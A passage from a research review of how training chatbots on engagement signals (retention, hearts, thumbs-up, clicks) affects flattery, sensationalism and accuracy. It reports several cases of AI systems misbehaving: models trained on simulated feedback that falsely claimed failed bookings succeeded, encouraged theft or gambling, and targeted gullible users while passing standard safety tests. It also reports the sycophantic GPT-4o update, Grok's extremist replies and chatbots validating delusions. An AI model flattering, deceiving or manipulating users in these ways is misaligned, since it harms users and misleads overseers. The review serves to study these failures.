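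The two versions had the same name and similar origins, so the gap shows that tuning for appeal can raise a model's rank by dozens of places. It doesn't show that the experimental version was less accurate, because votes record which answer someone preferred, and a model could rise in the ranking by becoming more cheerful with no change in its accuracy.

### What raters reward regardless of truth

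The evidence that raters reward a trait is strongest for agreement and confident delivery. When researchers varied these traits, people gave higher ratings to answers that wrongly sided with them and missed more errors in answers that sounded sure. The evidence for length and formatting comes from a statistical adjustment of votes, so part of their apparent appeal may come from better content. The evidence is weakest for friendly wording, although training for it did reduce accuracy.

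Raters also reward truth, especially when an answer includes an explanation and the evidence is readily available. This explains how InstructGPT could repeat fewer common misconceptions than the version before it and still fabricate more often. A rater may recognise a common myth at once, but to find an unsupported detail, they have to compare the answer with its source line by line.

Hardly any of this work measured sensational content. Sharma and colleagues came closest by using misconceptions, but they sorted these by difficulty, not by how startling they were. Findings about agreement may not apply to sensational claims, because a startling claim that contradicts the user would lose the reward for taking their side. Raters' preference for confidence is more likely to favor such claims, since "goldfish forget everything after three seconds" sounds surer than a careful summary of the research.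 To isolate the effect of sensational content, an experiment would have to give raters true and false answers to the same question, matched for length, confidence and agreement, and vary only how exciting they were.

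## The first models trained on retention, likes and user feedback, 2023 to 2024

A developer can ask paid raters to look for errors, even if they miss many, but a user who sends another message or clicks on a headline has not judged whether anything is true. Developers are drawn to such behaviour as a training signal because it is cheap and plentiful. InstructGPT's paid raters had compared answers to about 33,000 prompts. By 2023 Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, had 50 million examples that its users had produced by chatting.

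### How Chai turned conversations into rewards

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe what the company did with them. Its chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then did the following:

1. They split each conversation into examples, one for every chatbot reply, together with the messages before it.
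2. They labelled each reply 1 (engaging) or 0 according to what the user did. One scheme gave 0 to the last reply or last few replies before the user stopped writing, and 1 to all the earlier ones. Another gave 0 to any reply that the user had asked the chatbot to regenerate.
3. They trained a reward model, a small version of GPT-2, to predict the label.
4. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

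The last step, called best-of-N selection, has a limited effect because it leaves the chatbot unchanged. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are sensational. At least one of four candidates will be sensational 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4), so a reward model that always scored sensational replies highest would raise their share to 59%. If only 1% of replies were sensational to begin with, their share could rise to no more than 4%.

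The team tested the method by randomly assigning live users to the chatbot with or without a reward model. They compared three reward models in the main test, which ran for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
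| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Avoiding requests for another reply improved retention more. Such a request is a kind of complaint, which makes it more like a rating than continuing the conversation is. None of the reward models was trained on retention directly, so it was only an outcome.

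In a shorter test with more training data, conversations became 51% longer. The abstract's figure of "up to 70%" may combine this result with a further 14% gain from choosing among 16 candidates instead of four.

These signals are also affected by things other than what a reply says. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Half of all conversations lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% ran past 500. Every reply became a separate example, so a 500-message conversation supplied about fifty times as many examples as a ten-message one, and the heaviest users had the most influence on the reward model.

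Irvine and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to predict engagement well enough to select replies that bring people back. They did not measure accuracy, and it is not obvious what accuracy would mean for a chatbot playing a fictional character. They also did not analyse how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones, so the study cannot show whether the replies became more sensational or less true.

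### What users' hearts rewarded

Meta later trained a general-purpose assistant on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

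| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The model also ended conversations too readily, because users often give a heart to a closing message. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Chai's continuation label would have penalised a goodbye that ended the conversation, so two engagement signals can reward opposite behaviour.

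When Han and colleagues read the replies that had received hearts, they found that some were factual answers that users apparently thought were correct. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Users may therefore have rewarded apparent truth without the reward model learning to do so. They gave hearts to one reply in a thousand, mostly for warmth, so the hearts may have contained too little information about truth for the model to learn from.

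The paper gives no figures for this weakness and does not report whether the trained models made more factual errors. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to sound warm made more mistakes, which is a good reason to check these models too.

Other researchers have tried to learn more from people's behaviour. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded 59 people's mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. A reward model matched people's preferences 64% of the time with these data, up from 55% with the text alone.

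Users' next messages may reveal more about accuracy, because users can say what was wrong, as in "no, goldfish remember things for months." *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on such follow-ups that barely changes the model when the next message is unrelated to the reply. The benefits are uncertain, though. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), training on the content of users' feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Users' corrections can also be wrong, and a model that learned to accept all of them would become sycophantic.

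### Training on simulated thumbs-up feedback

The worst effects documented in the experiments so far were excessive cheerfulness and needless goodbyes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what would happen if some users gave positive feedback to harmful or deceptive answers. They used a *simulated audience*, a set of language models given human profiles and asked to react as those people would.

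The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, to imitate feedback buttons like those in ChatGPT. They trained the model toward the first group and away from the second, then generated new conversations and repeated the process.

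| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | Encouraged it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Said the booking had succeeded, ignored the error or discouraged the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Left out the drawbacks, so that users took the risk more often |
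| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and praised the plan as clever. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful after the same training.

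The booking setting is the most relevant to accuracy, because the model made a plainly false statement about something it had just done. Users could not see the error message, so they gave their feedback before they could find out they had no ticket. If they had given it on the day of the flight, they would have rated the same answer badly. Any signal that developers collect at the end of a conversation has this weakness.

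### Targeting the users who reward it

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users. Some were *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval, and the rest preferred appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving appropriately with the others.

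A simple calculation shows why a small minority can be enough. Let g be the share of gameable users, G the extra reward that a harmful answer earns from each of them, and L the reward it loses with each of the others. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, harmful answers pay only when

g × G > (1 − g) × L

With g at 2%, G would have to be more than 49 times L for harmful answers to every user to raise the expected reward. If the model can distinguish gameable users from the rest, it can give harmful answers only to them, which raises the expected reward whenever G is above zero. The model can learn to do this because the user's profile is part of the prompt, and training can favour different answers to different prompts.

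The profiles in the 2% experiment made gameable users easy to identify, because they described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers therefore tried less obvious clues, with equal numbers of both kinds of user. In one test, the only difference was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to use it. In another, the opening messages were identical, and the model had to tell the users apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

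Neither of the two main remedies worked reliably. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model was still rewarded for avoiding bad news, so it steered users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

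Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. An average over ordinary prompts can easily miss behaviour that appears only with a few users.

### Whether simulated users prove anything

The researchers arguably created the weakness that the model exploited. They wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward bad answers, and their booking tool always failed. They also acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because taking a harmful risk reliably made users happier with the chatbot.

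Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show such behaviour can emerge, not estimate how common it is. Their result requires only that a small minority of real users give exploitable feedback. Repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators, though Chandna and colleagues later found serious flaws in its training set-up.

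The reply is convincing about what training does once exploitable feedback exists, but it cannot show how many people give such feedback, or how strongly. Cheng and colleagues have since found that real people give higher ratings to answers that endorse their questionable conduct, which makes the therapy and political settings more plausible. The booking setting doesn't require unusual psychology, because users can't penalise errors they can't see.

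Meta's experiment with hearts is the closest comparison that involved real users. The models' rate of unsafe replies rose only from 11.4% to about 12.8%, but Han and colleagues had kept a separate reward for safety. They also reported an average over test prompts, which cannot show whether a model treated a small group of users differently.

In 2023 the press reported that a man had died by suicide after talking with a Chai chatbot. The published screenshots resembled the behaviour of the models Williams and colleagues trained, and they think engagement training of the kind Irvine and colleagues described could have contributed. The resemblance does not establish that it did, because a chatbot can encourage self-harm for other reasons.

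### Text trained on clicks and likes

Advertisements and headlines give developers a clearer signal than conversations do, because many people respond to different versions of the same item. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to rewrite advertisers' text. The reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of advertisements with the same image and audience but different wording. It picked the version with more clicks in only 57% of new pairs, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

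In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, even this weak reward raised the click rate to about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for a model trained to imitate selected advertisements. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks and how many versions advertisers created, but not whether the claims were true. Advertisers chose which texts to publish, so they could reject a wrong price, though they had less reason to reject a flattering exaggeration.

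The clearest evidence that training on clicks can produce sensational language comes from headlines. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, Tong Wang and K. Sudhir of Yale fine-tuned a model on the results of Upworthy's headline tests. The share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. Hyperbole also increased, and the vocabulary became narrower. These figures measure wording, not false claims, but many of the headlines were probably exaggerated, since it is unlikely that nearly half of Upworthy's stories were shocking.

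Robertson and colleagues had found only slight preferences among readers in the same archive, where one extra negative word raised clicks by 2.3%. *Clickbait?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an older experiment that rewarded a Chinese headline generator for resembling headlines that had drawn many comments. One version produced a headline about wearable devices that ended with the nonsensical phrase "this message message pity introduction", and the reward model gave it 0.99996 out of 1. After the team limited the influence of the reward, human judges, who also rated fluency but not truth, called 60.8% of the headlines sensational.

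Training on likes can work in a similar way. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, fine-tuned one model on the most-liked tenth of emotional comments about climate change and another on a random selection. They estimated the appeal of each generated comment by finding the most similar real comment and counting its likes. The average was 7.25 likes for the model trained on the most-liked comments and 2.20 for the other. Nobody saw or liked the generated comments, so this shows only that the first model's comments resembled more popular ones.

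The team did not score the comments for truth, but they trained one model on comments that accepted climate change and another on comments that denied it. In this sample, the false position had no advantage in likes. The acceptance model's estimated likes were 3.23, compared with 1.91 for the denial model and 2.37 for a version trained on more extreme denial.

Developers can also try to separate what attracts readers from what misleads them. Wang and Sudhir had a language model propose reasons why some headlines did better, such as leaving a question open or focusing on a main character. They tested these explanations on other headlines and used the successful ones to guide fine-tuning. According to ScienceBlog, about 150 people chose the resulting headlines as best 44% of the time, in a comparison that included ordinary AI headlines and the human originals. *LLM-guided headline rewriting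 for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) addresses faithfulness more directly. It strengthens chosen engaging features only as long as the headline keeps its meaning and does not exaggerate what the article says.

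## Chatbots in public use that were tuned to users' reactions, 2025 and 2026

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the users who rewarded harmful answers were language models. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real people. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering.

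### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two post-mortems. In the shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in more detail.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score whether each answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

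In an invented example, the primary reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.6 points. If OpenAI adds only one signal, the honest answer still leads by 0.4 points, but if it adds both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, training with one new signal would cut the odds of the model giving the flattering answer rather than the honest one to less than a fiftieth of their starting value. Training with both would raise those odds more than sevenfold.

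OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it, including an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
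| A/B test | Users preferred the update's answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

The two accounts differ on how clear the staff's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said the update had felt off, and the Times describes the update as too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Either way, OpenAI released the update because it gave users' reactions more weight than its testers' doubts.

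Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had described the update as an improvement to memory and to problem-solving in science and mathematics. The company later admitted the notes had given users too little information.

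This case comes closer than any other in public use to supporting all three links between an audience's tastes and a model's behaviour. Users in the A/B test preferred the more flattering version, OpenAI acknowledges that their feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the model became more agreeable after training on it. The main uncertainty is the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the new reward. According to the Times, the company's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y and annoying" included the one from late March that the company restored. The new reward probably strengthened a tendency that the model already had.

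The case also concerns flattery, not sensational or false claims. Praising the idea of a soggy cereal cafe is bad business advice rather than a factual error. Neither post-mortem reports whether the update made more factual errors than the previous version.

The preference for flattery may not have lasted. Someone who enjoys a compliment in one answer may tire of compliments in every answer, and a short test would miss this. The people who complained may also have had different tastes from those in the test. OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. That should help with compliments that become tiresome, but long-term satisfaction still measures what people like.

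The company also added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to let problems with hallucination, deception or personality block a release, even when the only evidence is staff's impressions and A/B test results are good. It also planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback. According to the Times, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### Return rates as a measure of success

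Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues did not see why this mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure, and the flattering update won the A/B test partly on that basis.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that OpenAI rewarded the model for return visits during training. But choosing between finished versions by their return rates also favours whatever brings people back, much as Chai's app did when it chose between four candidate replies. In an invented example, a developer tests five versions, and flattery and return rates have a correlation of 0.5 across versions. If both are normally distributed, the version with the highest return rate will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above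 the mean for return rate and 0.58 above the mean for flattery, although nobody chose it for flattery.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People often do return to things because they are useful, but they also return to things that are bad for them. In research by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore weak evidence of benefit, although the research does not show that heavy use caused harm, since lonely or unhappy people may have used ChatGPT more.

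The pressure to bring users back continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder. In October, Turley told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by year's end. OpenAI could meet that goal by making ChatGPT more useful, so the goal alone does not show that the company loosened its standards.

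Some users preferred the agreeable model. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, many of the model's remaining users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. The protests are evidence of a strong preference in a small group, although people who never changed the default model may have shared it to some degree.

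### Grok's instruction to be engaging

A developer can also ask for engaging answers directly, without training. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted extremist replies and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted by Wccftech, xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update had been active for 16 hours.

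The company tested variations of Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three that it identified:

- speak bluntly, even when that offends politically correct readers;
- match the style and mood of the post it is answering;
- reply like a human, "keep it engaging" and do not repeat what the post already contains.

According to xAI, these lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its core values to produce an engaging reply. They also led it to reinforce views that users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

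These lines were part of a prompt, not a training reward. They affected Grok's replies only while they were in place, and nobody had derived them from measurements of what readers liked. The incident therefore supports none of the three links, but it does show that Grok could already produce extremist replies when instructed to write engaging ones. Preference training amplifies answers a model can already give, so rewarding Grok for engagement in such threads could have made extremist replies more common.

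It is unclear how much the request to be engaging contributed. The instruction to match the tone of a post could by itself make a chatbot echo an extremist thread, and xAI's statement did not separate the effects of each instruction. When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to write for higher engagement, the models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning, so such a request does not always produce outrage. A company also has a reason to blame a few lines of text instead of its model. Musk, quoted by PolitiFact, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", which sounds more like a trait of the model.

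### Teaser endings in early 2026

In March 2026 ChatGPT users complained that its answers had begun to end like clickbait. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes examples from a Reddit discussion on 7 March. An answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without saying what it was. Another offered to reveal a "life changing hack" that took three minutes.

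Some users said the information promised in ChatGPT's teasers did not exist or never came. If they were right, the teasers were fabrications as well as irritations. A fact-checker who examined only the main part of the answer would have missed them.

On 16 March, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". OpenAI did not say what caused the teasers, so it is only an inference that training for engagement produced them. It is a possible cause because a teaser invites another message, and Chai's reward for continuing the conversation would probably have favoured it. MediaCat suggested that ChatGPT might have learned the habit from users who asked follow-up questions during testing, but OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment.

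The best available test suggests that the teasers came from the website's system prompt instead. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* describes asking GPT-5 models how to rake a yard, a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. Without a system prompt, none of 450 answers contained one. If the true rate had been 1%, the chance of seeing no teasers in 450 answers would have been about 1%. There were also none in 864 answers that eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to a wider set of questions. On the website, teasers seemed to appear in several models at once, and the raking question still produced them on 16 March but not on 17 March. A change to shared instructions would explain this more easily than retraining each model would.

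The dates of the first teasers come from people's posts on social media, so the timing is uncertain. Training may also have taught the models to write teasers only in response to prompts like ChatGPT's, which tests without a system prompt would miss. The researcher accepts that training may have made the behaviour easy to trigger. OpenAI's announcement does not settle the question either, because its release notes cover changes to system prompts as well as models. In January 2026, for example, the company had listed a change to GPT-5.2's system prompt.

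The same test suggests that training did produce a milder habit, ending answers with an offer to do something more. Even without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini ended 71% of its answers this way, compared with 17 to 18% for most of the Claude models and 6 to 7% for Google's. A system prompt that asked for livelier endings could turn such an offer into a teaser. OpenAI may also have seen nothing wrong with these offers at first. Its showcase for the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March included an answer about archery that closed with an "If you want" offer. Thirteen days later, OpenAI promised to reduce the use of that phrase, among others.

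There is no sign that the clickbait wording returned in the next few models, although offers of further help continued. OpenAI says in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that its new default model asks "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". In *Serious Report*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a teacher objected that GPT-5.6, like GPT-5.5, kept suggesting next steps despite explicit instructions to stop. Another user described a similar problem. These suggestions were ordinary and did not hint at withheld secrets, and two complaints cannot show how common they were. Neither source covers the GPT-6 models.

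It is also uncertain whether people like teasers. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar showed 203 adults mock social media posts that were true or false, with or without clickbait styling. Participants said they would be less likely to engage with the clickbait versions and found them less credible, and the loss was larger for the accurate posts. People may click on things they say they would ignore, as Upworthy's success suggests. But the result shows another way engaging wording can undermine accuracy, because readers may come to doubt a true answer that ends like an advertisement. The teasers are not firm evidence for any of the three links, since OpenAI has not published how users responded to them or whether any training signal rewarded them.

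### How users rated chats that distorted reality

Anthropic has looked more directly at whether users reward false beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models rate each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several risks. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

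One risk was *reality distortion potential*, meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counted as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or providing fabricated information as severe. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) was severe.

In the moderate and severe cases, Claude distorted reality most often by validating what users already believed. The next most common problem was false precision, such as a confident prediction about something nobody could know. Fabrication was rare. In some of the worst conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were spying on the user, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These claims were sensational, and they were also sycophantic because the user already suspected the plot and wanted to hear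 that it was real.

Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality, and to those in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

Anthropic reports that these ratings tended to become poor once users had acted on what Claude wrote, and that some users regretted sending messages it had drafted. But The Decoder notes that people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them continued to give good ratings.

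That exception limits what developers can gain by waiting for feedback. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, users would have found out that the answer was false when they had no ticket. Someone who believes in an imaginary conspiracy may never find out, so even a rating collected months later could reward the falsehood. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would have the same weakness.

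These results support two of the links, at least for false beliefs that users bring to the conversation. Users seem to like having those beliefs confirmed, and their thumbs-up ratings reflect this. The researchers also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher and did not reliably penalise such answers. This suggests that the preference can persist in a reward signal that developers design partly to reward honesty.

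The comparison of ratings is observational, however. People who discuss their relationships may give more thumbs-up than people who ask for help with code, whatever Claude says, and personal conversations also had a much higher risk of distortion. Users rate a whole exchange, so some may have been rewarding sympathy rather than the false claim. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the feedback data during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute this to any model, because the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. The study therefore does not show that training on ratings made Claude distort reality more often.

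### Policies on engagement and whether practice matches

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update, so the update broke an existing policy. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they had come to do, but that it also tracked whether they came back. The company could therefore still reward return rates, which had helped get the flattering version chosen.

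The company has since made the Model Spec more specific. In September 2025 it added a section called "No other objectives", which bars the model from pursuing goals of its own beyond its instructions. In October it added guidance on responding to delusions without reinforcing them, and a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should respond to questions that rest on false or unsupported premises.

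These rules describe how a model should behave, not how OpenAI should choose between versions. A model with no goal of keeping users could still win an A/B test because its answers happen to keep them. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour addresses this more directly, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the company keeps that promise, because they rarely learn which versions it rejected.

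In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to be sycophantic and not to encourage engagement or reliance that is against a person's genuine interest. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person is, someone people return to because they gain something of value. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that took place before the constitution was published, so their results cannot show whether it changed Claude's behaviour. The results show that Claude sometimes fell short of this standard, and that a company relying on thumbs-up ratings could have missed those failures.

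There is better evidence that OpenAI's later models became more accurate. In tests that OpenAI ran on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. With the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI had used people's reactions to find answers they liked, but in this second test it used them to find mistakes.

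## Models trained to win over simulated audiences, October 2025

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media, using the audiences' reactions as feedback. They had another model check the messages to compare accuracy before and after training, a comparison missing from OpenAI's post-mortems on GPT-4o. In the paper's headline result, a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation.

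The title of El and Zou's paper refers to Moloch, a god said to demand child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the reference through Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander used the name for races to the bottom, in which competitors give up things they all value to avoid losing to one another. El and Zou argue that sellers, politicians and influencers could enter such a race by tuning language models to beat their rivals.

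### How the training worked

Each task began with a real Amazon product description, congressional candidate's biography, or news article from CNN or the Daily Mail. El and Zou used 1,024 texts per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models to be both appealing and accurate. For social media, the model had to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

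The first training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same text, with some reasoning before each.
2. GPT-4o mini played 20 characters, who each read the two messages, commented on them and chose one to buy, vote for or like.
3. El and Zou kept the message that most characters chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other.
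4. They fine-tuned the model to imitate the winners.

If *a* is the source text and *m* is the winning message with its reasoning, this training minimises

L1 = −(average of log p(m | a))

which makes the winning messages more probable. The second method, *text feedback*, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments, t1 to t20, on the two messages:

L2 = L1 − (average of log p(t1 | a, both messages) + … + log p(t20 | a, both messages))

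A vote shows only which pitch won, but a customer may also comment that they liked the choice of colours. El and Zou hoped that predicting the comments would teach the model which parts of a message worked.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on the test texts. An equally good model would win 50% of the comparisons.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
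|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

El and Zou also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's system rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

### What GPT-4o found in the messages

To look for harmful side effects, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each message with its source text and asked it a yes-or-no question about each behaviour. They call these questions *probes*. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

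| Behaviour | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
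| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Qwen trained with text feedback showed the 188.6% rise, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The "7.5% gain in engagement" means the trained model won 57.5% of its comparisons, 7.5 percentage points above an even split, not that posts got 7.5% more likes.

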